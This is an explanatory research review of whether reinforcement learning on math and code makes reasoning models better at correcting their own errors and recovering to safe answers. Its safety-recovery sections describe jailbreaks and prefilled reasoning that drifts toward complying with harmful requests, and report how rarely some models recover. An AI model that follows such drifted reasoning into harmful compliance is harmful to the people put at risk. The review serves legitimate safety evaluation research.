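# Does reinforcement learning for reasoning improve self-correction and safety recovery in language models?

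## What exactly is being claimed?

Reinforcement learning for reasoning trains language models on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. Models trained this way write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and they often stop, notice a mistake and try something else. Some researchers think this habit could be useful well outside mathematics. A model can start going along with a harmful request because someone has tricked it or because its own reasoning has led it to do so. Perhaps a model that catches its mistakes in algebra would catch this too, and return to a safe answer.

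### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far, including the user's question and whatever it has already written, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The model can't delete earlier tokens, so a wrong number on line two stays there, and every later token depends partly on it. The model can correct itself only by writing more, something like "wait, that's not right", and then continuing differently.

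A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace and then a final answer. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a model π that, given a request x, produces a trace z with probability π(z | x) and then an answer y with probability π(y | x, z). The trace influences the answer but doesn't fully determine it. Reasoning models differ from earlier chat models because of their training. They generate both the trace and the answer in the same way that chat models generate text, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) finds no obvious structural difference between most reasoning models and those earlier models.

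### Four ways to train one

Every language model first learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. Developers differ in what they do next, and those differences matter a lot for this question.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses to requests. These responses tend to contain few mistakes or corrections. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted words such as "wait", "however" and "hmm" in several common fine-tuning datasets and found a median of zero per example. In two large datasets of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

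In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses and say which they prefer, instead of giving the model examples to copy. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and training pushes the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly. Tsui argues that this also favours polished responses, since people prefer a response with no errors to one that makes an error and corrects it.

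Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preferences with an automatic check. The model attempts a problem, and a program compares its final answer with the known one or runs its code against test cases. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which a function r(x, y) returns +1 if response y to problem x is correct and −1 if it isn't. Training adjusts the model to maximize the average of r over its own attempts. In practice, common algorithms compare a group of attempts at the same problem. Every token in a response gets the same reward. A response that contains a mistake but corrects it and reaches the right answer therefore gets the same reward as one with no mistakes, so the model gets nothing extra for self-correction itself.

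Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on examples written by another model, usually a stronger one. If the teacher's text is full of "wait" and second attempts, the student learns to write those too, even though it received no reward for right answers.

The claim is that RLVR on mathematics and code alone, with no mention of harm in the reward, would make a model better at returning to safe behavior. Researchers also use the name RLVR when the automatic check is a safety classifier and the training problems are harmful requests, as Zhang and colleagues do. That method trains for safety directly, so a safety improvement from it would be less surprising.

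### Correcting a mistake

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that researchers use "self-correction" to describe both models that revise their own text unaided and systems that consult search engines or run code. In this report, the term means that a model notices and repairs an error in its own output without being told that the output is wrong.

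Tsui's simplest test uses the sum 1 + 1. Tsui wrote the answer 3 into the model's own response, as if the model had just said it, and let the model continue. The model ended its turn without correcting the 3. When the same wrong answer was in the user's message instead, the model objected and gave 2, so it could do the sum. A self-correcting model would have continued after the 3 with something like "wait, that should be 2" in the same response.

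Correction in a later turn is different. Suppose the model has finished, and then the user replies that 3 is wrong or a calculator returns 2. The model may well fix its answer, but it has relied on outside feedback to find the error. Even a neutral request to check the work gives the model a chance to look again that it would not otherwise have had.

Much of the early pessimism about self-correction concerned these later turns. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reported that the models of the time struggled to fix their reasoning without outside feedback. Kamoi and colleagues, who surveyed work up to May 2024, found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves in general tasks when merely prompted to criticise their own answers. They found better results when models received reliable outside feedback or had been fine-tuned for correction on a large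 scale. These findings don't refute the claim, because they predate today's reasoning models and mostly test something else, but they do show why it matters whether the model or an outside source notices the error.

Tsui turned the 1 + 1 comparison into a measure, the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's own output) / (accuracy when the same error is in the user's message)

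A blind spot of 0 means that the model does equally well whether the error is in the user's message or its own response, and 1 means that it never recovers from an error in its own response. Tsui found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small distilled model, reached the right answer on trivial questions 90.6% of the time when the user had made the error and 46.2% of the time when the error was in its own response. That gives a blind spot of 0.49. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 0.645.

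Tsui planted these errors, though, and says the figure doesn't estimate how often models leave mistakes uncorrected in ordinary use. A model's own errors are "on-policy", meaning they come from the text it tends to write, and it may find them harder to spot for the same reason it made them. The same problem arises with safety.

### Recovering from an unsafe start

Safety recovery is a return to a safe final response after the response or its reasoning trace has become unsafe. For example, when a user asks for something the model should refuse, the model might weigh the request in its trace, start planning how to fulfil it, then reason that this would cause harm and decline in its final answer.

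Zhang and colleagues measure safety recovery with a recovery rate, the share of unsafe reasoning traces that still end in a safe answer, or P(y safe | z unsafe). A guard model, which is a separate classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe while the reasoning unfolds, identifies the unsafe traces.

Everything to the right of that bar matters. The rate leaves out all the cases in which the trace never became unsafe, so it can move in the opposite direction from safety overall. Some invented numbers show how. Out of 100 harmful requests, one model refuses 90 from the start, goes wrong on 10 and recovers once. Its recovery rate is 10%, and it ends safely 91 times. Another refuses 40 from the start, goes wrong on 60 and recovers in 30 of them. Its recovery rate is 50%, and it ends safely only 70 times. Most people would rather deploy the model with the worse recovery rate! (The rate also depends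 on the guard, since a stricter one will count more traces as unsafe to begin with.)

Real models can also refuse direct harmful requests reliably but rarely recover once their reasoning has started towards compliance. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small distilled model on STAR-1, a set of examples of safe reasoning. It then scored 98.1 out of 100 on a benchmark of direct harmful requests, but only 1.0 on a test where the reasoning had already moved towards compliance in small, innocent-looking steps. The second test is surely harder, but that doesn't fully explain the low score, because the same starting model scored 97.5 on the direct requests and 23.5 on the harder test after a different training method aimed at recovery.

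The source of the unsafe text also matters. In many experiments the researcher writes it as a "prefill", which is placed at the start of the model's response or trace for the model to continue. This is the safety version of Tsui's planted 3. Zhang and colleagues object that such fixed openings cover only a narrow range of the ways a model goes wrong, and that they differ from what the model would have written itself. A good score on prefills is therefore only some indirect evidence of how well a model recovers in ordinary use.

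*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) uses "safety recovery" to describe a system outside the model that monitors its reasoning trace and inserts a short corrective phrase when the trace turns unsafe. This cut the success of jailbreaks (prompts built to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse) by 30 to 60%. It may be a good defence, but the claim requires the model to notice unsafe reasoning without help.

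### Three links

With those distinctions in place, the claim breaks into three parts:

1. RLVR on reasoning tasks makes models correct themselves more.
2. The self-correction they learn there also acts on unsafe content.
3. The effect holds across models, attacks and training recipes.

Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true. For example, reasoning models might often correct themselves because of something other than RLVR, such as fine-tuning on examples full of corrections.

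RLVR might instead teach self-correction that stays within mathematics. A mathematics checker marks answers as wrong but never marks a step as harmful. To recover from an unsafe trace, a model has to treat helping with something dangerous as a reason to stop and reconsider, and it's not obvious why practice at algebra would teach that. Zhang and colleagues start from the observation that reasoning models often recover from ordinary errors but, under jailbreaks, frequently don't recover from unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues call it intuitively reasonable that the ability to think things through would make models more trustworthy, but report that recent work did not support this.

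Evidence about safety in general is different from evidence about this transfer. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models* points to findings that reinforcement learning for reasoning can make models that handle both images and text easier to jailbreak, but *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) argues that RLVR can improve reasoning without degrading safety. Even if the second paper is right, a model could refuse as often as before without recovering more often.

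Finally, the effect could be real for one model under one attack but absent for other models or attacks. Safety scores vary widely even for a single model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B (a small model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family) scored 95.2 on direct requests and 48.9 on one set of jailbreaks before any extra safety training. A recovery result from one benchmark therefore needs to be repeated on others before it can support a general claim.

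### The trouble with "reasoning model"

The link from RLVR to self-correction is hard to test because the term "reasoning model" describes what a model does, not how it was trained. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that was fine-tuned on examples its developers chose partly for their reflection and checking, then trained with RLVR, then fine-tuned again, and finally trained with reinforcement learning that also rewarded harmlessness. If such a model recovers from an unsafe trace, the recovery may come entirely from the other training stages rather than from RLVR on mathematics.

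Training histories can differ even within one model family. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the flagship models went through an initial fine-tuning on long reasoning traces, RLVR on 3,995 problems, further fine-tuning and a broader round of reinforcement learning. The six smaller models, including Qwen3-8B, instead learned from the flagships by distillation, which took about a tenth of the computation. They first learned to imitate the larger models' responses, then generated their own while training moved their token probabilities towards those of the larger models. This second phase is on-policy, but it isn't RLVR because it doesn't check whether answers are correct. Some models go through both distillation and reinforcement learning. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists fine-tuning, then distillation, then reinforcement learning.

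Studies of self-correction and safety routinely compare these models side by side. One of Tsui's comparisons includes four Qwen3 models. Tsui describes the family as trained with reinforcement learning, but according to the Qwen3 report, two of the four are distilled. The distilled models reached the right answer on planted errors 84.3% and 84.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% and 87.6% for the two flagships. The gap is small and the flagships are also bigger, so it would be rash to attribute the gap to RLVR. Tsui also found that DeepSeek's distilled Llama models, fine-tuned on about 600,000 reasoning traces, had a blind spot 84.1% smaller on average than the ordinary models used as baselines.

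So imitation can instill much of the habit. RLVR may still play a part, since the teacher that wrote those traces was trained with it and its effects may reach the student through the text. But a distilled model can't show what RLVR adds to imitation. The same caution applies to the safety results, because all three models that Zhang and colleagues started from were distilled. Those models' failures to recover are therefore mainly evidence about distilled models. A cleaner test would train one copy of a base model by RLVR on mathematics and another by distillation on the same problems, then compare how often each recovers from an unsafe trace and gives a safe answer.

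## Does this training make models better at correcting their own mistakes?

The pessimism of 2023 was about intrinsic self-correction, which *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* defines as a model trying to fix its first response using only its own abilities. Models at the time sometimes became less accurate when they tried this, which means they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. A model that doubts itself more often may therefore be no better at correcting itself.

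In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported more hopeful results from R1-Zero, an experimental model described in *DeepSeek-R1*. R1-Zero is a better test than the released model, R1, which was trained with a mix of methods. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped SFT and applied RLVR directly to a base model, which had only learned to predict text. DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers and responses that followed a required format. It instructed the model to reason before answering but didn't ask it to check its work.

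R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its responses grew longer, and it increasingly went back over its reasoning or tried another method. At one stage it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment".

So RLVR can bring out the habit of reflection without any fine-tuning examples to copy. It's harder to tell whether reflection made R1-Zero more accurate, because the two rose together while RLVR was also changing other things about the model. DeepSeek's printed example of an aha moment doesn't show whether reflection helped. The model is solving an equation with nested square roots when it stops, writes "wait" several times and writes that it will re-evaluate. It then squares both sides, as it did the first time, and the excerpt ends before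 any answer. The growth in response length is also hard to interpret. DeepSeek attributes it to the model's own adaptation, but the company doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200 and reports that length and accuracy both jumped there.

### Planting the mistake

It's easier to measure correction when the experimenter knows exactly where the error is. That is the advantage of Tsui's planted errors.

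Self-Correction Bench has three datasets. The easiest contains 286 questions about as simple as 1 + 1, such as which letter comes after A, each with an answer that is off by one or reversed. Another contains 1,313 school word problems, each with a worked solution into which GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked that each mistake led to a wrong answer. The hardest contains 448 mathematics problems with errors that language models actually made.

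Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, shows how wide the gap can get. On the word problems, it reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the user had made the mistake, and 1.9% of the time when the mistake was in its own response. Its blind spot was therefore

1 − 0.019 / 0.652 = 0.971

The model could usually deal with the error, but it almost never did so when the error was in its own turn.

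The 14 non-reasoning models varied widely around their 64.5% average. On the trivial questions, Llama-4-Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own response, while Qwen3-14B with reasoning switched off recovered from 0.4%. Tsui also found an average blind spot of 62.8% on logic and object-tracking puzzles. Two Anthropic models also had the blind spot, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

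Reasoning models did far better. Their blind spots were small, and some were negative, meaning the model recovered from its own errors more often than from the user's. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, got 91.6% of the word problems right when the error was its own and 88.9% when it was the user's, for a blind spot of about −0.03.

That seems to support the claim that RLVR teaches self-correction. But this last model is distilled, and Tsui's other experiments give more reasons to be careful about attributing self-correction to RLVR.

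### Cheaper ways to get the same result

Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two passes over 5,306 short reasoning traces and no reinforcement learning. The blind spot fell by an average of 76.0% across the three datasets. On the word problems, the model recovered from 36.3% of its own errors, up from 1.9% before fine-tuning.

(The 76.0% flatters the method slightly. The blind spot is a ratio, so it also shrinks when a model gets worse at handling the user's errors, and on two of the three datasets this one did. On the word problems that score fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. But most of the improvement is real, as the jump from 1.9% shows.)

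Over 98% of those traces came from non-mathematical sources, yet the model improved on mathematics. Tsui takes this to mean that the traces taught a general pattern of reviewing one's work rather than facts about any subject. The 84.1% average reduction in DeepSeek's distilled Llama models, which were trained on about a hundred times as many traces, is consistent with this explanation.

Tsui reduced the blind spot without any training by adding "Wait" after the planted error and letting the model continue. The average reduction across the 14 non-reasoning models was 89.3%. Adding "But" or "However" also helped, though less. The table shows how often six models, and the reasoning model or mode corresponding to each, recovered from errors in their own responses, averaged over the three datasets.

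| Model without reasoning | As it is | With "Wait" added | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% (DeepSeek-R1-0528) |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% (phi-4-reasoning-plus) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% (thinking mode) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.4% | 86.0% | 84.5% (thinking mode) |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% (thinking mode) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% (thinking mode) |

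Adding one word closed nearly all of the gap between DeepSeek-V3-0324 and its reasoning counterpart, and two of the Qwen3 models did better with the word than with their full reasoning mode. The models could evidently already fix these errors, but nothing triggered them to do so.

The researcher supplied the word "wait", which strongly hints that something is wrong, so this isn't quite self-correction in the sense that matters here. A reasoning model that writes "wait" unprompted is doing something the ordinary model isn't. Every item in the benchmark also contains an error, so a model that doubted everything it wrote would not be penalized.

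The Qwen3 rows instead compare each model with itself, because users can switch Qwen3 models between a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode. Qwen3-32B, one of the two flagships that went through RLVR, recovered from only 4.5% of its own errors with thinking switched off. If RLVR made the model better at correcting itself, that improvement mostly disappears in non-thinking mode. Tsui's explanation is that the formatting that marks the mode leads the model to draw on a different distribution of text.

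Tsui also looked inside two small models for what was preventing correction. A model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers called activations. Tsui recorded these at the end of each planted error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's, and took the average difference. Subtracting that difference while the model processed its own error made its activations more like those for a user's error. On the word problems, this raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's recovery rate from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" worked better but barely moved the activations in this direction, so there seem to be at least two separate routes to correction. In Qwen2.5-7B, the subtraction had a weaker effect on the word problems and no clear effect on the trivial questions.

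These results suggest that models fail to correct planted errors mostly because they don't use an ability they already have. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) adds mild support. In its experiments, a small Qwen3 model was asked to find the earliest wrong step in arithmetic chains and equations that each contained one planted error, and it often picked the exact step.

### Errors the models made themselves

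Tsui chose planted errors because, when a model leaves its own error uncorrected, nobody can tell whether it lacked the knowledge to recognise the error or had that knowledge and failed to use it.

As a check, Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Tsui fairly reads this as a lower bound on how often the models had the knowledge to correct themselves and didn't use it. But roughly nine in ten of these errors went uncorrected even when attributed to the user, the condition in which models usually do well. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached the right answer on 65.2% of the planted word-problem errors when they came from the user, but on only 9.9% of its own errors from another test set. The problems in that set were harder, but excluding the olympiad-level ones raised the figure only to 12.4%.

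The models in this check were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model. Still, the result implies that making a model more willing to stop and reconsider will help with errors it can recognise but won't do much about the rest.

None of Tsui's errors involved harmful content, either, so the benchmark can't show whether the habit carries over to safety.

### Second looks that rarely change the answer

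Other researchers have studied reasoning models' ordinary traces without altering the errors in them. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to mark every place where a trace reached a possible final answer, and human checkers agreed with 94% of a sample of these marks. The researchers counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection, so they could check whether reflection changed the answer.

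The models rarely corrected a wrong answer by reflecting on it. Over 90% of reflections either kept the previous answer or followed one right answer with another. In most cases, less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. This was true of both distilled models and those trained with reinforcement learning. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

That 2% is low partly because most first answers were right, which left nothing to correct. The share of wrong first answers that the model corrected is a more useful measure, and Kang and colleagues give enough data to estimate it for Qwen3-8B. Its accuracy across the five datasets averaged 80.9% when they stopped its reasoning at the first answer and 84.7% when they let it continue. So about 19% of its first answers were wrong, and reflection corrected a net 3.8 points, or roughly a fifth of them. The true figure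 is probably a little lower, because the detector that stopped the model made some mistakes, and the direct count puts the benefit of reflection at 1.4 to 3.5 points across all eight models. This is a modest gain from text that took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens.

*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that the first complete solution in a reasoning trace is usually the best and later ones often do harm. The paper compared first and later solutions from five reasoning models on the 2025 AIME and a set of graduate-level science questions. Its percentages exclude cases where the first and later solutions were both right. Among the remaining cases, later solutions corrected a wrong first solution 0.9% to 7.1% of the time and replaced a right one with a wrong one 13.0% to 21.2% of the time. Counting only the cases that began with a wrong solution,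 the correction rate was 1.1% to 8.2%. The share of right first solutions that were followed by wrong ones can't be calculated without the excluded cases.

The two papers disagree about whether reflection helps or hurts, even for the same model on the same test. For Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME, Jiang and colleagues found that later solutions changed right answers to wrong ones nearly three times as often as they corrected wrong ones. Kang and colleagues found that stopping the same model at its first answer cut its accuracy from 70.8% to 65.0%. The results may differ because one team divided the text at each possible answer and the other at each complete solution. The stopping experiment seems the better guide to whether reflection helps, because it compares final accuracy with and without the extra text. On that evidence reflection helps a little, but in neither paper does it look like the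 main reason that reasoning models get things right.

### Saying "wait" and fixing something

Counting words like "wait" is a poor way to measure how often a model corrects itself, though much of the excitement about R1-Zero rested on that word.

Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts signalling an earlier error into Qwen3-8B's traces. During its first solution, the model fixed the error 67.1% of the time. In later solutions, it made what the team calls fake corrections in 64.2% of cases, changing the wording but keeping the same faulty logic. In another 31.1%, it refused to correct the error or left it in place. Counting reflective words would not distinguish fake corrections from real ones.

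d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, used a stricter measure. They looked for points at which a model abandons one strategy for a different one partway through its trace, and had GPT-4o label them. Across more than a million traces on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, only about 6.3% contained such a shift. Traces with a shift were usually less accurate. For a small Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without.

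Models change course more often on harder problems, so the 18-point gap doesn't show that changing course caused the errors. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, the gap shrank to about 8 points. The remaining gap is also hard to interpret, because a model may be more likely to change course on an attempt that is already going badly. Attempts with a change of course could therefore score lower even if every change helped. The study does show that a change of course in a trace is no reason to trust the answer more.

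The same paper also reports an experiment in which each response was followed by a cue telling the model to reconsider and answer again. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones, about 23% of each group. Some of those answers would have changed without any cue, because tokens are picked partly at random. Accuracy rose because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that was right 80% of the time would become less accurate.

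Stronger models may well be better at telling which answers to keep, but Tsui's benchmark can't test this because the model is wrong every time. Reconsidering can only help there, so the figures for "Wait" don't show that more doubt is good in general.

Seeing its own earlier text can also make a model worse at correcting mistakes. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared two ways for small models to retry after writing a program that failed. They either saw the program and reflected on why it failed, or tried again without seeing it. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reflection did worse than the blind retry by 6.1 percentage points. At 7 billion parameters, the two methods did equally well, but reflection used 2.5 times as many output tokens. Models that saw their own failed program tended to write almost the same one again, and reflection only partly prevented this. The study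 tested correction in a later attempt rather than within one trace, and it did not test RLVR, but its results fit with Tsui's finding that models are not critical enough of their own text.

### What RLVR adds to a model that already reflects

The most direct evidence on RLVR itself comes from Kang and colleagues, who compared two mathematics models from MiroMind before and after it. Nearly all of the improvement came from more accurate first answers. In the smaller model, RLVR raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the benefit from later reflection by 0.1. In the larger model, it raised them by 4.6 and 0.3.

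Kang and colleagues found the same thing with fine-tuning. They trained two chat models on traces cut off after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text equal. Training on the longest traces instead of the shortest raised accuracy by about 4 points, of which only 0.3 came from better use of reflection. They then varied the proportion of training examples that contained a successful correction, from none to all. The proportion made no difference to how often the trained models corrected a wrong answer at the next attempt. The rate stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for the Llama model and between 3.6% and 4.6% for the Qwen model.

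This differs from Tsui's large improvement from 5,306 traces, most likely because the two studies measured different errors. The models in Tsui's study could already recognise most of the errors when somebody else made them, so encouraging them to recheck was enough. Kang and colleagues studied models' own wrong answers to competition problems, and a model that gets such a problem wrong may not be able to see why. Training on traces seems to make models more likely to act on errors they can recognise, but doesn't seem to help them recognise many more.

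This evidence isn't enough to dismiss RLVR. Both MiroMind models had already learned the habit of self-correction by imitating R1's traces before their RLVR began. Their results therefore can't show what RLVR does for a model that starts without that habit, as R1-Zero did.

The other reason is that Kang and colleagues count as reflection only what comes after the first possible answer. Suppose a model makes a mistake on line 4 of its working, notices on line 6, fixes it and reaches the right answer on line 20. The study would record this self-correction as a correct first try. Some of the 7.7 points could come from corrections like this. Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B makes most of its real corrections during its first solution, which gives the idea some support, although they had told the model about the error.

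d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's study covers the whole trace, so it can pick up some of these earlier corrections. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with the same reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used, and examined them every 50 steps. Changes of strategy didn't become more common as training went on, and they didn't become more useful either. That counts against the claim, but not very heavily. The longest runs lasted 1,000 steps, against R1-Zero's 10,400, and the gains on mathematics were between 4 and 8 points, where R1-Zero gained 62 on the AIME. A fixed slip on line 4 would also escape their measure if the model kept the same overall strategy. They tested DeepSeek-R1 as well, but they give two very different rates of shifts for it on the same problems, 4.96% and at most 0.25%, so not much can rest on that comparison.

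R1-Zero is therefore still the best evidence that RLVR gives models the habit of self-correction, but the evidence that RLVR makes their corrections succeed is much weaker. Researchers can also reward correction directly, which ordinary RLVR doesn't do. Kumar and colleagues did this with SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to improve on its first attempt. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro accept that SCoRe shows self-correction can be trained.

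## How could rewarding correct answers teach self-correction?

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers and formatting, yet the model began to recheck its work. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) calls the reason unclear, but the training algorithm suggests a fairly simple one. The algorithm makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, so if successful attempts contain rechecks, rechecking becomes more common.

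### One step of GRPO

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from its earlier DeepSeekMath work. One step goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward, say 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong.
3. The algorithm computes an "advantage" for each attempt, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group.
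4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

The advantage of attempt i, with reward rᵢ, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

GRPO also limits how far one update can usefully move a token's probability, and the standard version penalizes drift from a reference model.

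Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem. Six go straight to a wrong answer. The other two also make a mistake, but they stop, recheck, find it and finish with the right answer. Then:

- mean reward = 2/8 = 0.25
- standard deviation = √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433
- advantage of each correct attempt = (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- advantage of each wrong attempt = (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

(The exact numbers depend on which convention for the standard deviation the programmer picks, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by seven instead of eight gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

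Each token gets the same value as the whole attempt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. In the two successful attempts, the "wait", the recheck and the corrected line all get +1.73, although nobody rewarded rechecking itself. The original mistake also gets +1.73, because the algorithm doesn't distinguish the tokens that helped from those that didn't.

GRPO sorts this out only by averaging across attempts. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so anything that all eight attempts do is neither encouraged nor discouraged overall. The recheck appears only in the two successful attempts, whose advantages total about +3.46. If two of the failed attempts had also contained a recheck, the total for attempts with a recheck would have been about +2.31, and if all six had, it would have been zero. This simplifies by treating all rechecks as the same action.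 In general, though, GRPO encourages rechecking when attempts with a recheck succeed more often than the group's average, and discourages it when they succeed less often.

Rewarding correct answers reinforces rechecking as long as rechecking correlates with success. A recheck that changed nothing but happened to appear in successful attempts would be reinforced just as much, which may partly explain why so much reflection in trained models leaves the answer unchanged.

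Rechecking also makes a response longer, but the original version of GRPO can favour longer responses anyway because it averages over the tokens in each response. A wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gets half the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 1,000. Some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's responses may therefore have come from this bias and not from any benefit of reflection. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO, which removes the bias and uses tokens more efficiently.

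### Practising on one's own mistakes

Another way to teach a model to recheck its answers is to show it good examples. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this at Google DeepMind before developing SCoRe, as they report in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Their models answered a problem, were told there might be an error, and answered again. The instruction didn't reveal whether the first answer was right, but this is still an easier test than unprompted self-correction.

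Without further training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of competition mathematics problems right on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second. The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on text the model had produced. Training it only on cases in which it had corrected a wrong answer slightly widened the drop between attempts, from 11.2 to 14.2 points. Training it instead on artificial corrections, made by pairing wrong answers with right ones, turned the drop into a gain of 1.8 points. But when the artificial corrections were mixed with examples in which both answers were right, the trained model stopped correcting anything.

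Kumar and colleagues identify two problems. The first is that the examples contain the mistakes the model made before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes which mistakes it makes. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but substantially worse at correcting its own new ones. On-policy training avoids this because the model practises on answers it has just written.

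The second problem is that the model can learn to give its best answer first and then not change it. On-policy training doesn't solve this. Ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded the second answer improved both attempts but didn't widen the gap between them. On the training problems, the model gets the same reward for being right from the start as for correcting a mistake.

SCoRe deals with this in two stages. In the first, it rewards the second answer while penalizing the model for changing how it writes the first. The model can't earn more by getting the first answer right, so it has to learn to improve on it. In the second stage, SCoRe rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress:

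bonus = α × (reward for second answer − reward for first answer)

The constant α should ideally be above 1. Correcting a wrong answer earns +α, spoiling a right one costs α, and leaving things as they were earns nothing extra. (If α is above 1, the formula seems to make it profitable to get the first answer wrong on purpose, since a mistake followed by a correction earns 1 + α in total and two right answers earn 2. The model evidently didn't learn this trick, because its first answers became more accurate.)

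After SCoRe training, the model scored 60.0% on the mathematics benchmark MATH at the first attempt and 64.4% at the second. The 15.6% gain reported in the paper is the change in the gap between attempts, from −11.2 points to +4.4, not a gain in accuracy. The share of problems on which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, which accounts for 14.4 of the 15.6 points. The share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

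The programming result looks more like better correction. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the paper reports a 9.1% gain for Gemini 1.0 Pro, again measured as the change in the gap. The share of problems the model corrected rose from 7.9% to 15.2%.

In a comparison especially relevant to RLVR, the team trained a version of the mathematics model with rewards for a single answer and no second attempt. Its first answers were the most accurate of any version, at 61.8%, but accuracy fell to 59.4% when it tried to correct them. So rewarding correct answers made the model better at mathematics without making its second attempts useful. This doesn't settle whether such rewards teach self-correction in today's reasoning models, though, because any mistake fixed before the first answer would count towards first-answer accuracy.

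Unlike ordinary RLVR, SCoRe and *Multi-Layer GRPO* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reward correction directly. Multi-Layer GRPO feeds each answer back to the model with an instruction to double-check it, then runs GRPO again on the revised answers. A Qwen mathematics model scored 80.9% on MATH after ordinary GRPO and 90.4% after this method. The second score overstates the benefit of the training because it includes an extra pass over each problem, which the ordinary model didn't get.

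### Two attempts at a theory

In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to explain why reinforcement learning teaches correction better than imitation does. They divide a trace into writing candidate answers and deciding whether to stop or try again. GRPO gives both actions the same advantage, so a correct result reinforces a good decision along with a good solution. They argue that under imitation, the hundreds of tokens in a solution outweigh the few that express the decision.

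The second half of this argument is weaker. GRPO also sums its updates over tokens, so the solution outweighs the decision there too. Zhao and colleagues base their conclusion about imitation on a comparison with GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model, which isn't quite the same thing.

Their experiment is more persuasive. They trained copies of a Qwen2.5 model to multiply four-digit numbers by five-digit ones, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating examples that included rechecks. They then tested the models on multiplying three-digit numbers by increasingly long ones, with 100 problems at each length. The two models did about equally well up to five digits. At six digits, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 90% and the one trained by imitation scored 49%. At nine digits, the scores were 34% and 0%.

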